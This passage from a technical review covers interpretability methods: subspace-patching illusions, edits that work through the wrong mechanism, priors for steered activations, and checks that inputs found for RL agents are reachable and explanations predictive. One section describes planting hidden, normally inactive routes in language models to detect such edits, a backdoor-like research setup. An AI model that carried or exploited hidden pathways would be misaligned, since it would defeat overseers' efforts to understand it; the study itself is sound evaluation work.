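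In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this loss reduced divergence without making the edits less accurate. On synthetic data with ten classes, training on a version of the loss alone gave an earth mover's distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and both were more than 99% accurate. This training also worked better than DAS on classes left out of training. But the loss reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and even a small divergence can activate a hidden pathway.

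### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described a harmful case that involves directions instead of single units. Patching along a direction *v* of length 1 changes the activations *h* to

*h*′ = *h* + (*v*·*h*_source − *v*·*h*)*v*

Their toy network turns an input *x* into three activations, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, which equals *x*. The activation *h*₁ varies with the input but cannot affect the output. *h*₂ is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero.

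Patching along *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the two. If the input is 1 and the source input is 5, the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1). This gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch seems to have replaced the stored input, but *h*₃, which normally carries that input, still holds 1.

A similar effect occurs in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In the test sentences, two people go somewhere, one of them gives something away, and the model has to name the recipient. Patching along a direction that DAS found in one layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Part of this direction has no connection to the output, so patching that part alone does nothing. Yet when it was removed from the direction, patching reduced the preference by only 13.5%, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference.

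By contrast, a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average. After a similar removal, it still reduced the preference by 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend patching in the residual stream and checking more than the final output. They expect misleading directions in most layers that lie between two communicating parts of a network. They found one even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction is not good evidence that the layer has learned it.

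Several inventors of DAS objected to calling this an illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, showed that the removal test also rejects *h*₃, the activation that carries the input in the toy network. The direction for *h*₃ is (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that the output weights cancel leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. A large drop after removal therefore does not prove that a direction is misleading.

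Wu and colleagues agree that the geometry is common but consider the evidence from real models weak. The patch in GPT-2 changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Makelov and colleagues had argued that 46.7% is a lot for one component, because a few such components together would change the answer. Both teams conclude that the GPT-2 layer contributes little to the task, but they disagree about whether anyone should have taken the 46.7% as evidence of a larger contribution.

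### Detecting edits that work by the wrong route

It is hard to tell how often edits work by the wrong route, because nobody knows which routes a real network normally uses. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by planting hidden routes in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The routes were inactive on every test prompt, so they did not change the models' answers. After each successful edit, Liu and Chen switched the planted routes off. If the answer changed back, the edit had worked by the wrong route. They tested about 1.4 million edits on two tasks: choosing between "is" and "are", and choosing between "he" and "she".

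Earlier work used the distance between an edited activation and natural ones as a warning sign. Liu and Chen scored such measures by the chance that they rate a random successful wrong-route edit as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures scored 0.21 to 0.46, so wrong-route edits tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine edits were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking edit can trigger a planted route, while changing the answer by the normal route often takes a larger edit.

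Their alternative, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at what happens after the edit. It records the range of each later unit in natural runs that end in the same answer. It then repeats the edited run with every later unit held within its range, and computes

HPC = max(0, sign(*m*)(*m* − *m*_c)) / *M*

where *m* is the margin between the two possible answers, *m*_c is the margin with the units held in range, and *M* is the median size of the margin in natural runs.

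In the verb example, the margin is the score minus 0.5, so it is −0.5 or 0.5 in real sentences and *M* is 0.5. Copying *a* raises the margin to 1.5. In natural runs that end in "are", *d* is always 0, and holding it at 0 lowers the margin to −0.5, so HPC is 2/0.5 = 4. Copying *b* already leaves *d* at 0, so HPC is 0, which distinguishes this edit from copying *a* even though distance cannot.

When a planted route pushed individual units outside their normal ranges, HPC scored between 0.82 and 1.00. This is partly by design, because the method removes such activity, and Liu and Chen treat the result as a sanity check. A harder test used routes spread over 128 units, each of which stayed within its range, so that only the combination was unnatural. HPC scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models in this test. Moving the later activations toward natural combinations before holding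 them in range raised these scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most cases, but only to 0.48 for the largest model on the pronoun task.

Methods that search for a successful edit are especially likely to find hidden routes. When DAS trained on models with the more visible planted routes, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those routes. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty helped much less when DAS could not use the directions the model normally uses. At least 92% of its remaining successes on the pronoun task then depended on the visible planted routes.

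In models without planted routes, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits relied heavily on later units outside their normal ranges, which supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about how often the problem occurs in practice. The exception was the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the main directions. In that case, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task looked suspicious, although nobody can confirm that they used the wrong route. The low figure for standard edits also covers only routes that push individual units outside their ranges. In the models with planted routes, the same check caught 80% to 94% of wrong-route successes of this kind, but at most 2.6% of the others.

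### A generative prior for activations

Steering usually moves activations much further than patching does. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) measured steering vectors of length 210.80 and 20.22 in two language models, where the median natural changes in activations between prompts were 2.74 and 0.78. When the researchers shrank the vectors to the size of the natural changes, steering had almost no effect. In one model, a full-sized vector from a different task worked slightly better than the intended one, so much of the effect may have come from the vector's size.

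The direction of an edit also matters, because natural activations can lie along a curve. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), steering in a straight line pushed a model's predictions away from the intended distribution of numbers, while steering along the curve kept them closer to it.

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models to learn the distribution of natural activations without assuming it has a particular shape. They used one billion residual stream activations from Llama models processing web text. The diffusion models had between 0.5 and 3.4 billion parameters, so some were larger than the smaller Llama model whose activations they learned.

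To correct a steered activation *h*, the method rescales it, mixes it with random noise *ε*,

*z* = (1 − *t*)*h* + *tε*, with *t* = 0.5

and then removes the noise in 20 steps. The diffusion model fills in what the noise has hidden with values typical of natural activations. A larger *t* allows it to correct more of the activation but preserves less of the steering.

Luo and colleagues checked the diffusion models with the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spreads of two sets of activations. For the smaller Llama model, the best diffusion model's samples were 0.53 from real activations, and a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions were 1.99 from them. Two sets of real activations were 0.22 apart.

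Strong steering often makes a model repeat itself or write nonsense. When a diffusion model was used to correct the edited activations, the text expressed the intended concept more strongly at the same level of fluency, as judged by another language model. This held for steering with sparse autoencoder features and for three personality traits. In one example, steering toward scientific testing methods made the model repeat "the determination of the method", but with the correction it wrote a normal sentence. In steering toward positive sentiment, diffusion models trained with more compute gave better results.

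These results show that the correction improves the text, but not that the steered model produces it through a natural mechanism. The diffusion model uses only the edited activation, and Liu and Chen found that an edit can look natural in that activation and still work through the wrong mechanism.

### Typical activations that no prompt produces

An activation can be typical even if no prompt produces it. A language model's possible prompts, like a recurrent agent's possible histories, produce only scattered points in a continuous space of activations. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering almost surely produces an activation that is not one of these points. This holds even for steering vectors computed in the usual way, as the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts. If a vector is chosen so that the steered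 activation matches another prompt's at one token, the two will almost surely differ at the next.

They also tried to work backwards from activations to prompts in three small language models. Their algorithm tries every token in the first position until one produces the given activation, then moves to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from natural activations, but it failed at the first token every time on steered activations. The algorithm assumes the prompt has the same length as the original, so this test does not rule out that a longer prompt could produce the steered activations.

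An exact match is a very strict standard. Adding a millionth to one activation would usually make it unreachable, as steering does, but would hardly change what the model does. The proof also treats activations as exact numbers, whereas computers round them. Mishra and colleagues do not establish how close a steered activation can come to a natural one, which matters more for predicting behaviour than whether the two match exactly.

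Luo and colleagues' correction cannot guarantee a reachable state either, even approximately, because their diffusion model handles each token's activation separately. In the verb example, a prior trained on real pairs might correct (1, 0) to (1, 1), which is typical of plural sentences. But if the sentence began with "the key", the activations stored for those words would still match a singular subject. No sentence would produce this combination, even though each activation would be natural on its own. Luo and colleagues suggest modelling several tokens at once, which might catch such mismatches.

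## Checking that an input is reachable and an explanation predicts behaviour

A search can return an input that looks ordinary but that an agent could never reach, and people can misinterpret even ordinary inputs. A researcher who finds an input that seems to reveal something about the agent can run the six checks below, in order. A failed check limits what she can claim but rarely makes the input worthless.

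| Check | What failure looks like | What she may still conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the input valid under the environment's rules? | No state produces it | The network responds to it this way, and an attacker who controls the raw input could use it |
| 2. Does it have a reaching trajectory? | The rules exclude one, or the search finds none | If the rules exclude one, the state can still test what the agent has learned. Otherwise the question stays open |
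| 3. How likely is it? | It takes a very improbable run of events | The behaviour is possible, and an opponent might bring it about on purpose |
| 4. Does the network process it as it does real inputs? | Activations differ from those for real inputs in most layers | The response is real, but the network may produce it by an unusual route |
| 5. Does the agent behave as claimed in a closed-loop test? | It recovers, or does something else | The network has the response, but the response does not decide what the agent does |
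| 6. Does the explanation predict new cases? | Its predictions are no better than a simple guess | The behaviour is real, but its explanation is wrong or too broad |

Not every claim needs every check. A claim about an attacker who controls a robot's camera, for example, needs no reaching trajectory.

### From a picture to a state

Conventional programs often reject inputs they cannot handle, just as a square-root function can raise an error for a negative number. Riccio and Tonella (2022) point out in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that a neural network accepts any input of the right shape. An animal classifier will therefore name an animal even when given a picture of a car.

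An image counts as valid if a human expert can confidently give it one of the task's labels. Two automatic checkers and 220 people judged images from five test generators. The checkers accepted 84% of the images and matched people's judgments 78% of the time. Both checkers use an autoencoder trained on the classifier's training data and reject an image if the autoencoder reconstructs it badly. The checkers had trouble with visually complex datasets, and with simple images that people could still recognise but that looked unlike the dataset.

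This kind of validity is the wrong standard for an agent. People might reject an Atari frame with a missing object, although the console often draws such frames, and they might accept a Seaquest frame with two submarines. A stricter test infers which state the frame should show, loads that state into the simulator, and compares the resulting image with the frame.

Much of the groundwork already exists for Atari games. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) provides software that extracts the objects in a game from the running console. *HackAtari* (2024) uses the known links between memory cells and objects to change the game by overwriting cells. Some properties occupy several cells, so changing only one cell may create an inconsistent state.

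A synthetic frame has no corresponding console memory, so the researcher has to detect the objects in the picture, write their positions into memory, and try different values for whatever the picture omits. If a ball can move in four directions at three speeds, one frame gives 12 candidate states. If the simulator's picture differs clearly from the synthetic frame for every candidate, the frame is probably invalid.

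Even small differences between the synthetic frame and the simulator's version matter, because the agent may be responding to them. The researcher can test this by showing the agent both. If a unit responds strongly to the synthetic frame and weakly to the simulator's version, the generator's errors probably caused the response. She should use the simulator's version from then on.

### Searching for a reaching trajectory

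A state that loads may still be unreachable. *On the number of chess positions* (Osterlund, 2022) explains that no explicit rule of chess forbids White from having pawns on a2, a3 and b2 at once. But no game can reach this position, because pawns never move backward. The pawns on a2 and b2 therefore have not moved, and a pawn on a3 could only have come from one of those two squares.

Such short proofs are unusual. Gourion (2021) notes in *An upper bound for the number of chess diagrams without promotion* that it is usually hard to prove a chess position illegal. For most states, a researcher has to search for a trajectory instead.

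A forward search begins at a permitted starting state. The Go-Explore method, from *First return, then explore* (2020), keeps an archive of states it has visited. It picks one, returns to it by restoring the simulator's saved state, explores from there, and adds the new states it finds. If the archive also stores the actions that led to each state, it holds a trajectory to every state in it. To look for a particular state, a researcher could explore more often from archived states that resemble it, though resemblance is only a rough guide.

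A backward search begins at the target and lists the states that could have come just before it. In the 5×5 grid, where each move goes one column to the right, straight or diagonally, the possible predecessors of the top cell of the middle column are the top two cells of the second column. The start is a predecessor of the lower cell, which completes a trajectory. The upper cell's only predecessors are the top two cells of the first column. Neither is the start and neither has a predecessor, which proves that the upper cell is unreachable.

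Searching both forward and backward takes far less computation than searching in one direction. In the online discussion *Fast reverse move generation*, a chess programmer suggested finding a position 13 moves from the start by searching six moves backward from it and seven forward from the start. With 30 choices at each move, a one-way search would cover about 1.6 × 10^19 sequences, while the two shorter searches would cover about 23 billion in total. Osterlund replied that he already had code for this type of analysis.

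Many simulators can only run forward, but a researcher who already has a complete trajectory from a cruder simulator can still work backward along it. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* does this for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The method first finds a crash in the crude simulator, then repeats the same disturbances in the detailed one, where they may no longer cause a crash. It starts the detailed simulator ten steps before the end of the trajectory and trains an adversary to cause a crash from there. After each success, it moves the starting point four steps earlier, until it reaches the beginning.

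In one test, the crude simulator rounded every variable to one decimal place. A direct search in the detailed simulator took 46,800 steps to find a crash. The backward method took 13,320, or 2,840 if it began with the adversary from the crude simulator. Finding the original crash had taken 57,200 steps in the crude simulator, so the method saves time only if those steps run much faster than detailed ones.

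The method discards a candidate crash after moving the starting point back five times in a row without finding a crash in the detailed simulator. This rule saves computing time but doesn't prove the crash is impossible, because a longer search or a different route might have found it.

### When the search finds nothing

*The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* (Tromp, 2025) describes a random sample of 2 million positions from a set that contains every legal position and leaves out many obviously impossible ones. For each sampled position, Tromp, Osterlund and others either found a game that leads to it or proved that none does. Only 112,754 positions, or 5.6%, were reachable, so passing simple validity tests is weak evidence that a position can occur.

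Osterlund estimated that, given 100 million positions, his program would run for about 100 days on a 24-core computer and leave some 6,500 undecided. Judging by the earlier sample, about 1,200 of these would be unreachable and the other 5,300 reachable. Treating "no trajectory found" as "unreachable" would therefore be wrong for about four fifths of the undecided positions.

These figures depend on the program. Osterlund's also looks for proofs that a position is unreachable, which removes most unreachable positions before the final count. A program that only searched for games would leave far more of them undecided. For a position that either program leaves undecided, the accurate report is that a search of a certain size found no trajectory.

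### How often ordinary tests would meet the state

Suppose a state in which the agent fails occurs once in 100,000 episodes. The probability that 10,000 ordinary test episodes all miss it is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.905

so the tests miss it about 90% of the time. About 300,000 episodes would be needed for a 95% chance of meeting it at least once. A search can find the state much sooner, but the number of times a search returns a state says nothing about how often it occurs. To estimate that, the researcher needs ordinary runs or a method that weights each trajectory by its probability.

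Once she has the state, she can save it and start the agent there as often as she likes. Suppose she replays it 300 times and the agent never fails. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the limit for this situation in medical trials, where a small group of patients may show no side effects. If the true failure rate is *π*, the probability of no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *π*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

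*π*ᵤ = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 runs, the bound is 0.0099, or about 1%. The "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* describes, is a simpler approximation that gives 3/*n* = 3/300 = 1%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, she would need about 3,000 runs without a failure.

If the agent reaches the state once in 100,000 episodes and fails from there at most 1% of the time, multiplying the two rates gives at most one failure from this state per 10 million episodes. This bound assumes the first rate is exact, and it doesn't cover other states, even ones that differ only slightly from the saved one.

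The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If the agent and the simulator are both deterministic, all 300 replays are identical and the bound does not apply. The replays have to vary in something that also varies in deployment, such as sensor noise or other drivers' behaviour. A few runs are weak evidence even when they are independent. Gajcin and Dusparic used ten simulations to estimate whether a sequence of actions leads to a state where the agent makes the desired choice. A sequence that worked all ten times could still fail up to 26% of the time.

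### Running the agent from the state

Before the replays, the researcher can compare the network's activations on the input with its activations on real inputs, layer by layer, as Geirhos and colleagues did with visualizations. If the input is a generated frame, a large difference is a reason to distrust it. Another is that the agent plays badly on the state model's reconstructions. A large difference is a finding about the agent when a trajectory is known to reach the state. For example, every step was legal in the games where a simulated runner fell over at the sight of its opponent, and the runner's activations were still very unusual.

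A closed-loop test then shows whether the response affects behaviour. The researcher should write down what she expects the agent to do before running the test, because almost any behaviour can seem to fit an explanation afterwards. The CoinRun network briefly mistook part of the background for a coin, and its value estimate rose, but the agent's behaviour did not change. A claim that the agent chases such shapes would therefore fail the test, even though a claim that the network makes this mistake would pass.

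If the agent fails, the task may already have been impossible from that state. *SimPT* (2026), a system for training robots, has a procedure that can help check this. During each run, it saves the simulator's state at every stage of the task. After a failure, it restores the state from the most advanced stage and has a programmed expert try to finish. If the expert also fails, the system goes back to an earlier stage, and finally to the start.

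The system does this to collect corrective training examples, but the results can also show where a run went wrong. If the expert can finish from the second saved stage but not from the third, the robot probably made its decisive mistake between them. The expert's failure doesn't prove that the task was impossible to finish from the third stage, since a better expert might have succeeded.

### Testing claims about Atari agents

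Atrey and colleagues showed that researchers rarely tested whether their explanations predicted new cases. Of the 46 claims in the survey, 40 offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some would have been hard to test, such as the claim that a Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

One of the three exceptions is a good model for such tests. Researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they added a pellet right beside the route. An agent that had learned to collect pellets should have taken it, but this one ignored it and carried on as in training.

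Atrey and colleagues recommend that anyone making a claim from a saliency map state which objects the map highlights, what the agent has therefore learned to represent, and what behaviour results. "The agent looks at the bricks" then becomes "the bricks are highlighted because the agent has learned to recognise a gap in them, so it will move the paddle to aim there". The longer claim can be proved false because it predicts what the agent will do.

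Saliency methods usually blur or mask pixels, which changes the picture without changing the game's state. Atrey and colleagues instead used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which researchers can set every part of the state. The game then redraws the picture, so it always matches a valid state, although ordinary play may never lead there. They tested three claims, each with three kinds of saliency map.

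The claim about aiming at gaps in Breakout failed even when the ball and paddle were moved along with the bricks to keep the relative positions of all three similar.

Four edits to the displayed score tested the claim that an Amidar agent uses it as a guide: resetting it, randomising it, fixing it, and counting it down from 3,000. Across these edits and the types of saliency map, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in highlighting was never above 0.29. The agent did depend on the display, so the claim was partly right, but the maps failed as a way to judge how the display affects behaviour.

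The third claim is that the Amidar agent recognises nearby enemies and avoids them. If so, the maps should highlight an enemy more strongly as it approaches. In 1,000 real recorded frames, one kind of map showed a weak trend in that direction, with correlations between distance and highlighting of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. The trend mostly disappeared when the researchers tested it directly by moving the enemies, with correlations ranging from −0.13 to 0.13.

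This shows only that the maps are poor evidence that the agent notices nearby enemies, and the agent may still notice them. The team also tested just one type of agent on two games, so the three failures are weak evidence of how many of the other claims are wrong. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them.

### Predicting the behaviour of 270 classifiers

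In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether they could predict a network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs from its internals on familiar ones. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to nest properly.

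| String | Equal numbers? | Properly nested? | Type of string in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ((() | No | No | Yes |
|)( | Yes | No | No |

All the networks classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. Only strings like the last one show which rule a network follows, and the networks differed widely on those. Some had learned to count, and others had approximately learned nesting. Another 18, all with a single layer, accepted new strings that began with an opening bracket. They could not have been using that rule on familiar strings, because it misclassifies many of them.

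The researchers then examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control how much it draws on each symbol. Using only familiar strings, they found some heads whose attention distinguished positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. A network needs this distinction to check nesting but not to compare totals.

Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the nesting rule on most new strings. But only 68% of the networks that followed the rule had such a head. The 96% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some training settings always produced the nesting rule, with or without such a head.

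A harder test was to predict the behaviour of networks not used to fit the predictor. Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a network that follows the nesting rule above one that does not. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Information used | New networks, familiar training settings | New networks, unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of such a head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
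| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

With familiar settings, the networks' depth and amount of regularization predicted the rule better than their internals did. Depth and regularization were almost useless with unfamiliar settings, but the internals still helped predict the rule.

Li and colleagues tested whether these heads carry out the nesting rule by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly. They grouped the networks by how their heads behaved on new strings. In networks with one type of head, the change made the networks follow the nesting rule less, as expected. In networks with the other type, it made them follow the rule more, so those heads had been reducing rule-following even though their presence predicted it. On familiar strings, the same change lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points on average and would have revealed almost nothing.

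An explanation can therefore fit realistic inputs and still be wrong. The familiar strings were as realistic as inputs can be, since they came from the same source as the training data. Yet testing on them could not show whether a network was counting or nesting, or that some heads worked against the rule they seemed to implement.

The study is a demonstration under favourable conditions. The networks had at most about 150,000 parameters, the researchers knew the main candidate rules in advance, and they could compare hundreds of networks. In a second experiment, with 79 small language models that turned statements into questions, predictions based on a similar sign were correct for 76% of the models that had it. Disabling the relevant attention heads made almost no difference to behaviour.

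Correct predictions also do not guarantee an explanation. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory of AI has to predict data nobody has seen yet, but note that someone could make such predictions by fitting a curve to past results without knowing what causes those results.

A researcher with a single agent cannot look for patterns across hundreds of networks, but she can test competing explanations on new cases where they disagree. If an agent brakes in 95% of states, an explanation that always predicts braking will be right 95% of the time even though it explains nothing. Likewise, ten thousand correct predictions on ordinary CoinRun levels would not show whether an agent is pursuing the coin or the end of the level, but testing it on a few dozen levels with the coin moved away from the end would begin to show which.
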